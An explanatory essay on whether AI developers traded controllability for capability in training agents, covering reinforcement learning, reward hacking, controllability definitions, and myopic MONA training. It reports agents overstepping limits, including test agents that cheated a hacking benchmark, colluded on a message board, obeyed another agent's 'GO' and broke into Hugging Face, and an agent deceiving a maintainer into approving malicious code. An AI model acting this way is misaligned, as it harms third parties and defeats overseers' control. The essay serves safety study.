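# Whether AI developers traded controllability for capability in building agents, and the alternatives of myopic, process-based and narrow systems

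## How AI agents are trained, and what it means to control them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose agents to complete long tasks with little supervision. Critics hold that the companies gave up control over their systems to get capable agents sooner, when they could have built other kinds of systems that are easier to stop and steer. Others answer that competition left the companies no choice, or that no safer design would have been as useful. Judging between these views requires knowing how developers train agents and defining control precisely enough to test.

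### From answering to acting

A basic chatbot responds to a prompt with text, and the reader decides what to do with it. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe the early versions of ChatGPT as only reacting to prompts, for example by summarising documents or writing poems on command. An agent built on a similar language model can look for information it lacks and form its own sub-goals. If asked to buy a cinema ticket for this evening, it might check what is showing, read reviews, recall which films the user liked before and buy a ticket, though the user specified none of those steps.

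Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and autonomy, which means doing all this without outside intervention. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not usually count as an agent because it only makes predictions. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has a low degree of agency. Autonomy matters most for control because it makes a system useful by removing some human decisions from the process. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it must avoid a collision faster than it could consult anybody.

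A small software repair shows the difference between answering and acting. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes a demonstration used to show a language model how an agent should behave. A user reports a bug in a script meant to print the first ten prime numbers. A chatbot would suggest a corrected line and leave the user to try it. The agent in the demonstration creates an empty file, copies the script into it and runs it. The output includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The agent works out that the loop that looks for divisors stops too early. Python leaves out the upper end of a range, so the script tries to divide 9 by 2 but never by 3. The agent edits that line and runs the script again, and it correctly prints the primes from 2 to 29. After going through a checklist, the agent ends the run with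 a "submit" command. It took six actions in all, and from the third onwards it had results from running the script to work with.

Training tasks are larger than this but have the same structure. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes a typical task as consisting of a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project, a sealed-off working copy of the software in which the agent can run commands, and a set of automated tests. Some tests check that the agent has fixed the reported problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before.

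### Policy, step, reward and return

Developers use reinforcement learning, a family of training methods, to turn a language model into a competent agent. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule scores the attempt numerically, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

A *step* is one action together with the response it brings. In the repair task, an action is a command plus any reasoning the model writes before it, and the response is whatever the computer prints. The agent never sees the full state of the software, only the history of its own actions and their results. The agent acts according to its *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training changes it by changing the model's internal numbers, called parameters.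 A *reward* is a number that the scoring rule assigns to a step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the run, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set the training of chatbots and of agents side by side. In the usual preference-based training of a chatbot, a run consists of one prompt and one response, and training maximises the expected reward of that response. For an agent the objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

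$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, which determine its policy. A run has T steps, numbered from 0, and each r is the reward for the action at the step given by its subscript. 𝔼 is the average over the runs the policy would produce. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

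Suppose the six-action repair earns a reward of 1 for the last action, submitting, and nothing for the others. With γ at 0.9, the return counted from the first action is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Training can therefore make the first action, creating an empty file, more likely even though it earns no immediate reward, because runs that begin that way tend to end in a working script. With γ at 0, which amounts to what researchers call myopic training, the first five actions would get no credit. Golubev and colleagues add up the rewards with no discount, so the first action gets as much credit as the last.

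Training an agent to maximize the sum of its rewards can produce planning that nobody programmed in. However, the sum doesn't reflect why an early action helped. If an action at step 3 raises the reward at step 40, training reinforces it, whether it found the fault or made the fault harder for the scoring rule to detect.

### Training on outcomes

The rewards in the formula could come from many sources, including a person who reads every step. Outcome-based training rewards the system for the final result, however the system reached it. Golubev and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the agent's final change passes the whole test suite and 0 if it does not. The only other term is a penalty for long runs, which starts at ten steps and grows until it cancels the full reward at the maximum length.

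To train the model on that single number, they let it attempt each problem ten times and compare the attempts. Each run's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three runs in ten pass, the average is 0.3, each passing run scores about +1.5 and each failing run about −0.65 (leaving the length penalty aside). Training then applies that one score to everything the model wrote during the run. It reinforces a pointless detour in a successful run as strongly as the insight that solved the problem, and it discourages a good idea in a failed run. Much of this averages out over thousands of runs. Golubev and colleagues began with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that solved about 11 per cent of problems at the first attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. Fine-tuning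 on its own successful runs raised this to about 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39 per cent.

Software suits this method unusually well. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) argues that it is possible to measure whether the tests pass at the end, even though nobody can specify the correct sequence of edits. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, recommends running the code as the primary reward wherever a project has tests, and using other signals only as helpers. Tests also scale better than human review. Golubev and colleagues kept 7,249 of 21,336 training tasks after discarding, among others, those with unclear descriptions or with tests that gave different results on repeated runs. One pass over those tasks at ten attempts each produces more than 72,000 runs, many of them dozens of steps long. A computer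 can run the tests for all of them, but a team of engineers could not read that many transcripts carefully and would have to start again for the next model.

The method still wastes information. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the all-or-nothing test reward a standard recipe for software agents and point out that it gives a nearly correct repair the same zero as a hopeless one. They found that rewarding the share of tests passed does not straightforwardly fix this, since a hundred trivial tests can outweigh the one that matters. Many useful tasks also have no test suite. For example, a program cannot check whether strategic advice was wise, at least not within the time a training run allows.

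### Reward hacking

A test suite is a proxy for what its designer wants, so an agent can pass the tests without achieving it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The prompt that Golubev and colleagues gave their agent guards against this by forbidding it to modify existing tests and asking for a general solution instead of one hard-coded to the cases in the bug report. The reward enforces the request for a general solution only to the extent that the tests cover other cases. If they do not, a patch that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers scores as well as a repair.

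Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, the system gets a high reward for one undesired action. For example, a reviewer might score a bookkeeping assistant's answers one by one. When asked whether an expense is tax-deductible, the assistant says yes and cites a regulation that does not exist. The reviewer has no time to look up the regulation, finds the answer clear and helpful, and gives it full marks.

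*Multi-step* reward hacking requires a strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and none of them is sufficient alone. Suppose that the same assistant reconciles a firm's accounts every month, and that a program scores its work by comparing the finished ledger with a file of bank records. Early in the month, the assistant moves the transactions it cannot explain out of that file and into an archive. This earns no reward. At the end of the month, it submits its ledger, the program finds no discrepancy and the assistant gets a perfect score. Without the earlier move, the same ledger would have failed. The discounted sum links the two steps by passing credit for the perfect score back to the day the assistant moved the transactions.

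Somebody who inspected the assistant's actions one at a time could easily approve each of them, since firms do archive records and submit ledgers. Farquhar and colleagues give this as one reason the multi-step kind can be much harder to detect. Another is the number of possible sequences, and an early action can also undermine the checks on a later one. The usual remedy is to change the reward, but that works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour. The training method affects control because longer runs scored on their outcomes give a system more opportunity to learn strategies that its overseers do not understand.

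### What controllability means

People use "control" loosely in arguments about AI, to mean anything from a chatbot's politeness to the survival of human government. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define controllability more narrowly in *Position*, and argue that developers should treat it as a first-class objective. Under their definition, a system is controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs by sending it explicit signals, and if it stays as useful as before when nobody is sending one.

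The four parts are easy to picture in the case of a software agent:

- To interrupt it is to halt it in the middle of a run.
- To override it is to have an order from a higher authority prevail over its current plan, as when a project's maintainer forbids a change that the bug report asked for.
- To redirect it is to give it a different goal or route while the work continues.
- To constrain it is to hold it within limits, such as a single folder, for the whole of the run.

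The condition about usefulness rules out a system so restricted that it does nothing. The word "reliably" rules out an agent that acknowledges a restriction and then looks for a way round it, which Li and colleagues report seeing often in their own tests. They therefore ask that a control signal stay in force across later steps and tool calls.

An earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), treats external control as a spectrum from none to direct control, and allows the controller to be a human or another external agent. It also notes that handing over control takes time and interrupts both sides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further than the four-part definition. Under interruptibility, it requires that operators can reverse an agent's actions as well as stop them,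 and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Reversal is a sensible addition, because an agent halted halfway through moving a customer database may leave matters worse than if it had finished. The same document says developers should build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. An operator can then kill the process or withdraw a file permission without the model's cooperation. Redirecting an agent is harder to secure in this way, because the model still has to understand the new instruction and act on it.

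### Obedient, competent, well-meaning

Controllability differs from reliability, which roughly means making few errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how severe a failure's consequences are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists governability as a further quality for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, which suggests that engineers do not assume it follows from the other four.

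An agent can be controllable but unreliable. For example, a coding agent might stop as soon as anyone tells it to and never leave its assigned folder, yet fail at three out of four repairs. But incompetence can also become a failure of control. If this agent misreads the instruction "leave the payment code alone" and rewrites that code, the instruction did not constrain it, whereas a file permission would have blocked the change.

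Alignment is the other closely related concept. An aligned system pursues the objectives that some party intends it to pursue. Imagine an agent that orders medicines for a hospital, shares the hospital's goals for its patients, and does the job better than the staff did. A pharmacist who has heard a rumour of a product recall tells it to stop. The agent judges that patients will fare better if the orders go out, and carries on. It may be right, but it still fails the first of the definition's four parts, and the pharmacist could not have known beforehand whether it would be right this time.

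Whether such an agent counts as aligned depends on how strictly the word is used. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and holds that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. By that standard, the hospital's agent is misaligned if its developers meant the staff to be able to stop it. Li and colleagues maintain that alignment does not guarantee control. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns perfect alignment and the second concerns the imperfect alignment that training produces. Nobody can show that the systems already in use are perfectly aligned, so plans for them should assume that alignment does not guarantee control.

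*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adds that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, so a company's failure to solve alignment does not by itself show that it gave up control. The paper also points out that a system that faithfully follows its developer may refuse a user's instructions, which leaves the user with less control. Any claim that a system is controllable therefore needs to specify who can control it.

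### Four other designs

Critics of general agents point to four alternatives. Myopic training reinforces each action using only the feedback on that action, not rewards that come later. Process-based supervision rewards each step that a supervisor judges to be good, without using the final result. A narrow system is trained for, and capable of, only a limited range of tasks, such as playing Go. A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions, as AlphaFold does, and leaves people to pursue goals in the world.

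## What a deliberate trade-off would be, and whether capability and control conflict

The accusation that AI companies traded control for capability contains several claims, and people on both sides often offer evidence for one as if it settled the rest. Taken apart, it has four premises:

1. Agents trained for capability are harder to control than some alternative the companies could have built.
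2. The companies knew of that alternative.
3. Building it would have cost them capability or speed.
4. They declined it for that reason.

If the first premise fails, the companies gave up no control and there is nothing to explain. If only the second fails, they lost control through ignorance, and the question becomes whether they should have looked harder. If the third fails, they look worse, because they lost control and got nothing in return. The fourth can fail while the others hold. For example, a company might know of a slower design but reject it because its engineers doubt that it is any safer, in which case it chose knowingly but did not choose capability over control.

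The third premise is about what was true, and the fourth is about what the companies believed. A company that rejected an alternative because it wrongly expected a large loss of capability was trying to make a trade-off, but it was mistaken. Minutes of its meetings could establish the fourth premise, but only building the alternative would test the third.

### Trading control and wasting it

Economists define a trade-off with a *Pareto frontier*. Suppose each design x that a developer could build, at a given date and budget, has a capability score C(x) and a controllability score K(x). Design y *dominates* design x if C(y) ≥ C(x) and K(y) ≥ K(x), and at least one of these inequalities is strict. The frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates. A developer whose design is on the frontier can gain more of one quality only by giving up some of the other, while a developer whose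 design is inside it can improve at least one without reducing the other.

Suppose a developer could build three coding agents. Agent A completes 80 per cent of repairs and obeys 60 per cent of stop orders. Agent B completes 70 per cent and obeys 90 per cent. Agent C completes 65 per cent and obeys 60 per cent. A and B are both on the frontier, and a developer who picks A over B gives up 30 percentage points of obedience for 10 points of repairs. C is inside the frontier. A developer selling C could switch to B and gain on both measures, so it cannot claim that more control would mean less capability.

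What a developer "could build" depends on the date and on earlier research spending. A design that existed only as a proposal in 2023 was not on the frontier that year, though money spent on it might have put it on the frontier of 2026. Critics who say that companies neglected safer designs often mean this slower kind of trade, made through research budgets. Whether a safeguard involves a trade-off also depends on what the capability axis measures, because a safeguard can delay an agent's release by months without making the agent less able.

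### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen costs

"Deliberate" can mean more than one thing. A developer might *intend* a loss of control, for example if it wants every job finished and so makes an agent that customers cannot interrupt. It might *foresee* the loss without wanting it, if it expects the new agent to be harder to stop but goes ahead because the agent will be worth more. The loss might also be *unforeseen*.

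A developer intended to lose control of an agent, rather than merely foresaw it, if it would have treated keeping control as a failure to fix. A developer that only foresaw the loss would be glad to avoid it. Hardly anyone accuses AI companies of wanting uncontrollable agents, so the charge worth taking seriously is that they foresaw a loss of control and accepted it. A company might also foresee the loss only as a possibility. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent and proceeds, it has accepted a risk, which is more deliberate than an accident but less deliberate than accepting a certain loss.

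### A race between two developers

The defence that competition left the companies no choice is easiest to assess with a small model. Two developers, A and B, each choose between a controllable design that takes longer and a fast agent that is harder to control. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that developer, counting both profit and safety. A's result comes first.

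| | B builds the controllable design | B builds the fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds the controllable design** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds the fast agent** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B builds the controllable design, A gets 4 from the fast agent and 3 from the controllable one. If B builds the fast agent, A gets 2 from the fast agent and 1 from the controllable one. The fast agent is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both build it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by building the controllable design.

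Each developer here knew of the alternative, knew its drawbacks and rejected it because of them, so each choice was deliberate and all four premises hold. Yet neither developer wants the joint result, which both can foresee. Competition explains why they made the trade-off, but the trade-off was still deliberate. Competition also changes the remedy, because if A alone chose the alternative, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

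How much the race constrains a developer depends on the payoffs. Suppose that being the only one to build the fast agent is worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the law makes its builder pay for accidents. The controllable design is then A's best response to a controllable B, and the fast agent is its best response to a fast B. If A puts the probability that B shows restraint at p, the controllable design is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and the fast agent is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. The controllable design is better when p exceeds two thirds. In this version A's choice depends on how much it trusts B, so a developer that says it had no choice is in effect reporting a low estimate of p. It could try to raise that estimate, for instance by offering a commitment that binds only if the rival makes the same one.

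### Agents that do not yield

The first premise is that the fast agent is harder to control, and the race matters only if that is true. Some direct measurements exist. Li and colleagues, whose four-part definition of controllability is used here, built the ControlBench benchmark to go with it. It has 900 tasks in six categories of risk, including gathering information about internal systems and keeping unauthorised access to a computer. Each task gives an agent an objective and a safety or control condition, and specifies a behaviour that the agent must not complete. The agent fails if it continues towards that behaviour anyway.

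Li and colleagues ran the tasks on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model plan and use tools, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. The agent failed to yield in 63 per cent of cases. Adding publicly available safety skills reduced this to 58 per cent, or about 45 fewer failures in 900 tasks, and a system that selects skills automatically reduced it to 59 per cent. For gathering internal information, the failure rate was 93 per cent without these safeguards and never fell below 90 per cent with them.

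These results are poor, but they come from tasks built to be hard. Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks using known tricks for getting models to misbehave, such as role-play and harmless-looking context, and kept those with a real conflict between the objective and the control condition. The failure rate in everyday use would therefore be lower than 63 per cent. A more serious problem for the first premise is that the main experiments test only one model. They show that control over a capable agent is poor, but they include no weaker agent or system of another design, so they don't show that either would be easier to control. The remedy that Li and colleagues sketch would keep the capable agent and route all its tool calls through a separate layer that can block them. They present this as a direction for research, not a complete solution.

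The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, collects examples of a trend across models in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. The memo cites a 2025 finding by the testing group Apollo Research that more capable models scheme more, which roughly means that they covertly pursue their own aims. It also describes a 2024 OpenAI test in which a server that the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found another way to the answer through a flaw in the test software, where a weaker model might have stopped.

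The trend is suggestive, but tests of this sort don't separate willingness from ability. A model too weak to plan a deception will score as honest. Such a model is easier for an overseer to control today, but its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to an order it could evade.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

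The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task specifies a software flaw that the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many of them had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues give an estimate that nobody can break 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

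Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 of them used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they could produce the correct string for any task without solving it. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so all this effort could not have raised any agent's score.

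Of the four parts of controllability, constraint failed most clearly. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the intended flaw. The agents' written reasoning shows that many understood they were out of bounds. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and, a few words later, "Yet goal solution". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. A few declined, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

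OpenAI describes an agent that readily obeyed an order from another agent with no right to give one. The first agent had stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. The second then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

It is harder to judge how well OpenAI could interrupt the agents. The break-in began on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, when the company began stopping the runs. Neither account describes agents resisting shutdown. OpenAI was slow to interrupt them because the people who could have done so did not know about the break-in. The outside investigation covered nothing after 13 July, so this part relies on OpenAI's own account.

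The strongest link to the first premise comes from earlier, in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, an internal research model. It adds that training then reinforced the behaviour, which "may have contributed" to what happened in July. This fits the multi-step reward hacking that Farquhar and colleagues describe. It is also the least independently checked part of the record. The scope that OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues for the investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information. Commenters on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected to both restrictions. They also objected that most of the transcripts were read by an OpenAI model that had taken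 part in the attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is less clear whether OpenAI foresaw the danger. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with an earlier outage on 5 July did not grasp what this meant.

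### Can a capable system be easy to steer?

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) treats whether growing capability reduces control as a question for experiment. It defines steerability as how effectively engineers can change a system's behaviour, and argues that a system could be far more capable than people and still highly steerable.

His experiment uses open-weight Qwen3 language models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each size comes in a Base version that has only had its initial training, an Instruct version trained to follow instructions, and a Thinking version trained to reason at length. The models answered 76 written scenarios designed to tempt them into behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or copying themselves. Hoscilowicz added a short suffix to each prompt, instructing the model either to put uninterrupted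 completion of its objective first or to be transparent and comply with human overrides. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each reply proposed or endorsed the tempting behaviour, and the table gives the percentage that did.

| Model | Suffix urging completion | Suffix urging compliance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
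| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

A sentence or two of text moved the larger Instruct model from 82 per cent to 3 per cent, which counts against the idea that operators cannot change a capable model's tendencies. Much of this effect evidently comes from training to follow instructions, since the Base models respond least.

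The evidence on size is much weaker. With the compliance suffix, the larger Instruct model misbehaved in 2.82 per cent of replies and the smaller in 4.23 per cent, a difference of about one reply. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into a few percentage points. The gap between the two suffixes widened with size for the Instruct models but narrowed for the other two versions. Some of the good behaviour was also just refusal, which is safe, but a controllable system should also stay useful. With the compliance suffix, the larger Instruct and Thinking models refused about a fifth of the scenarios, while the smaller ones refused fewer than 6 per cent.

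The main reply is that these were single written answers. No model used a tool, met an obstacle or worked for days, and a model can write that it would accept being shut down without having to act on it. In ControlBench, where agents did have tools, explicit restrictions often failed, and the July agents had clear instructions too. Still, one of OpenAI's measurements supports Hoscilowicz in a setting with real actions. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the production version of ChatGPT, so the behaviour depended heavily on how people had set the model up, though it had looked like a settled trait of a very capable model.

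Steerability can also help attackers. Hoscilowicz distinguishes *authorised* steering, by builders and users, from *unauthorised* steering, by attackers, and notes that the same techniques often serve both. The agent that obeyed "GO" was too easy to steer. A developer who wants control needs a system that responds strongly to the right people and very little to anyone else, and a single measure of responsiveness doesn't capture this difference.

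### The reliable employee

Ordinary employment suggests another objection to the first premise. Most employers would expect someone who is good at year-long projects to stay on task at least as well as someone who is good at hour-long jobs, since anyone who got sidetracked at each setback would never finish a project. The long-term worker can presumably do the short jobs too. If the comparison carries over, training agents for long tasks makes them both more useful and easier to direct.

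The comparison works for holding to a goal, which is part of what an overseer wants. But controllability is mostly about what happens when someone with authority changes the goal or tells the agent to stop, and persistence can make the agent harder to redirect. Outcome-based training rewards an agent for getting past whatever blocks the result. That includes both a broken link and a supervisor's prohibition, unless something in training teaches the agent the difference, which a human employee has usually learnt long before starting work.

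OpenAI called the main model in the July incident a "highly-persistent internal model". Its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some took greater risks as they spent more reasoning effort. But some agents stopped working on their own assignment and instead collected access and information for the group, and others risked failing their assignment so that the group could learn how the scorer worked.

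A defender of the comparison can fairly answer that a good employee given an impossible job tells the boss, so the July agents were not good enough workers. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. If that succeeds, it will show that persistence and willingness to stop are separate skills that a developer can train together, and that the conflict came from what the company rewarded.

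Some theorists expect a more fundamental conflict between capability and control. They argue that anything able to reach distant goals despite surprises must keep steering back towards those goals, and so will behave as if it wanted them. Sceptics reply that a language model can write a novel, planting clues in chapter two that become important in chapter thirty, without pursuing anything outside the book. This shows that long tasks don't always require general ambition. But writing a novel doesn't involve overcoming resistance, and the theorists are worried about tasks in which people or events get in the way.

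### Ordinary failures of security and testing

A more mundane reading of the July incident is that OpenAI ran its tests badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI had also left off safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It had a system for monitoring the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, but did not run it on these evaluations. The test also included tasks with no solution. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the benchmark's builders had suspected some tasks were impossible, and that the models appear to have cheated because they reached the same conclusion.

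If this is right, OpenAI was inside the frontier, meaning it could have had more control without giving up capability. Monitoring does not reduce what an agent can do, and OpenAI calculates that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The hundredfold drop under production settings also supports this, though OpenAI does not say whether the models solved fewer tasks under those settings. OpenAI produced both figures after the event, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI also reports that the repairs brought significant cost and delays to its research, so operating without the safeguards had saved it time and money, even if it had not added capability.

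The usual reply is that better security will not be enough. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) attributes this view to researchers and reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes similar trouble in an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent invented several human identities and used them to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Incidents this widespread are hard to blame on one company's carelessness, though companies that use similar tests and training may well repeat one another's mistakes.

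The two explanations fit together. Poor containment made the break-in possible, and the agents' training and abilities made it likely that they would find the gap. An ordinary program in a poorly secured container stays there because it doesn't look for a way out, but the July agents searched for days, shared what they found and divided up the work. If a hundredth as many agents had taken part, there would still have been several, though so few could hardly have organised themselves as 700 did.

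Some writers accept that the incident was serious but reject the idea that the agents had gone "rogue". In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models had not known they were hacking and were just completing a task. Transcripts published a month later contradict the claim that they did not know, since many agents wrote that the activity was out of scope and then continued. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that general intelligence includes the ability to step back when events make a plan absurd and ask whether the plan itself is wrong. It claims that language models can only extend the story they are already in, and that the incident therefore shows the limits of their generality.

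Archer and Suhendra have to explain the agents that looked at the message board, judged the attack wrong and left. They could say that these agents were extending a different story, but then the theory allows for almost any behaviour. If their account holds, more general systems would question foolish plans and so become safer. But these systems might also question sensible orders, like the imagined hospital agent that stepped back, reflected and overruled the pharmacist.

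Whether the July agents were rogue, thoughtless or badly supervised matters little for the first premise, since on each account a capable agent went past limits that people had set for it. The accounts differ over which alternative would have been easier to control. On the security reading, it is the same agent with monitors running and fewer impossible tasks. Critics of general agents need a stronger claim, that a differently trained system would have had less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's own repairs partly fit the critics' view, because besides adding monitors and tighter isolation, the company is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for how it did a task as well as for whether it finished.

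## Myopic training with an overseer's forecast as reward

Myopic training removes much of an agent's reason to look for ways around its limits, because a better final score no longer reinforces the steps that led to it. Used alone, it would also remove most of the agent's usefulness, since the early steps of a long task rarely earn reward by themselves. Researchers have therefore proposed rewarding each step according to an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be.

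### Approval-directed agents

In a 2014 essay, copied on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an agent called Arthur that works for a man called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, whereas a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win. In a later note, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano states the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(a), which is how good the operator would consider that action upon reflection.

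Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so Hugh's judgment limits how well Arthur can do. Christiano answers that Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts the ratings. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that the real one would have to make in seconds. Hugh can also rate small internal decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore, and the resulting program might play much better than he does.

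The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur does not cross.

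The design is attractive for control because stopping is an action like any other. If Hugh would rate halting highest, Arthur halts and has no separate goal that halting would frustrate. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a half-hearted worker whose faults are easy to notice, whereas an agent with a wrongly specified goal would pursue it and have a motive to hide the error. Christiano was less sure that Arthur could match a goal-directed agent without an extremely capable overseer.

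### The myopic objective and MONA

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues published a method for training language-model agents based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). David Lindner, one of the team, told AI safety podcast host Filan (2025) that most of the ingredients were already in Christiano's essay and in later work on supervising an agent's process. The team contributed a precise version that developers could implement.

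Setting the discount factor γ to zero in the ordinary objective removes every reward after the first and leaves the myopic objective:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; r(s_i, a)$$

Here s is the situation at step i and a is an action available there. The policy π should pick whichever action earns the highest reward at once. MONA splits that reward in two:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; \left[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\right]$$

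The first term, r^I, is the instantaneous reward, which is often zero until the task is finished. The second term, r^A, is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent receives it immediately, so training can reinforce a useful early step without waiting for the result. Since training no longer passes later rewards back to earlier actions, it favours long-range plans only when they make sense to the overseer.

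In the example of the bookkeeping assistant that hides transactions to get a perfect score, suppose the overseer gives 0.6 for querying an unexplained transaction and 0.2 for archiving it, which looks odd but harmless. At the next step, the ledger's score will be 0.4 after the query or 1 after the archiving. With γ at 0.9, ordinary training credits the query with 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the archiving with 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so it favours the archiving. MONA uses only the overseer's ratings of 0.6 and 0.2, so it reinforces the query. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the archiving as a hack, provided they see no reason to prefer it to the query.

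The method requires only a small change to the training program, which now cuts each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and then updates the model as usual. The agent still works through the whole task and can still make plans.

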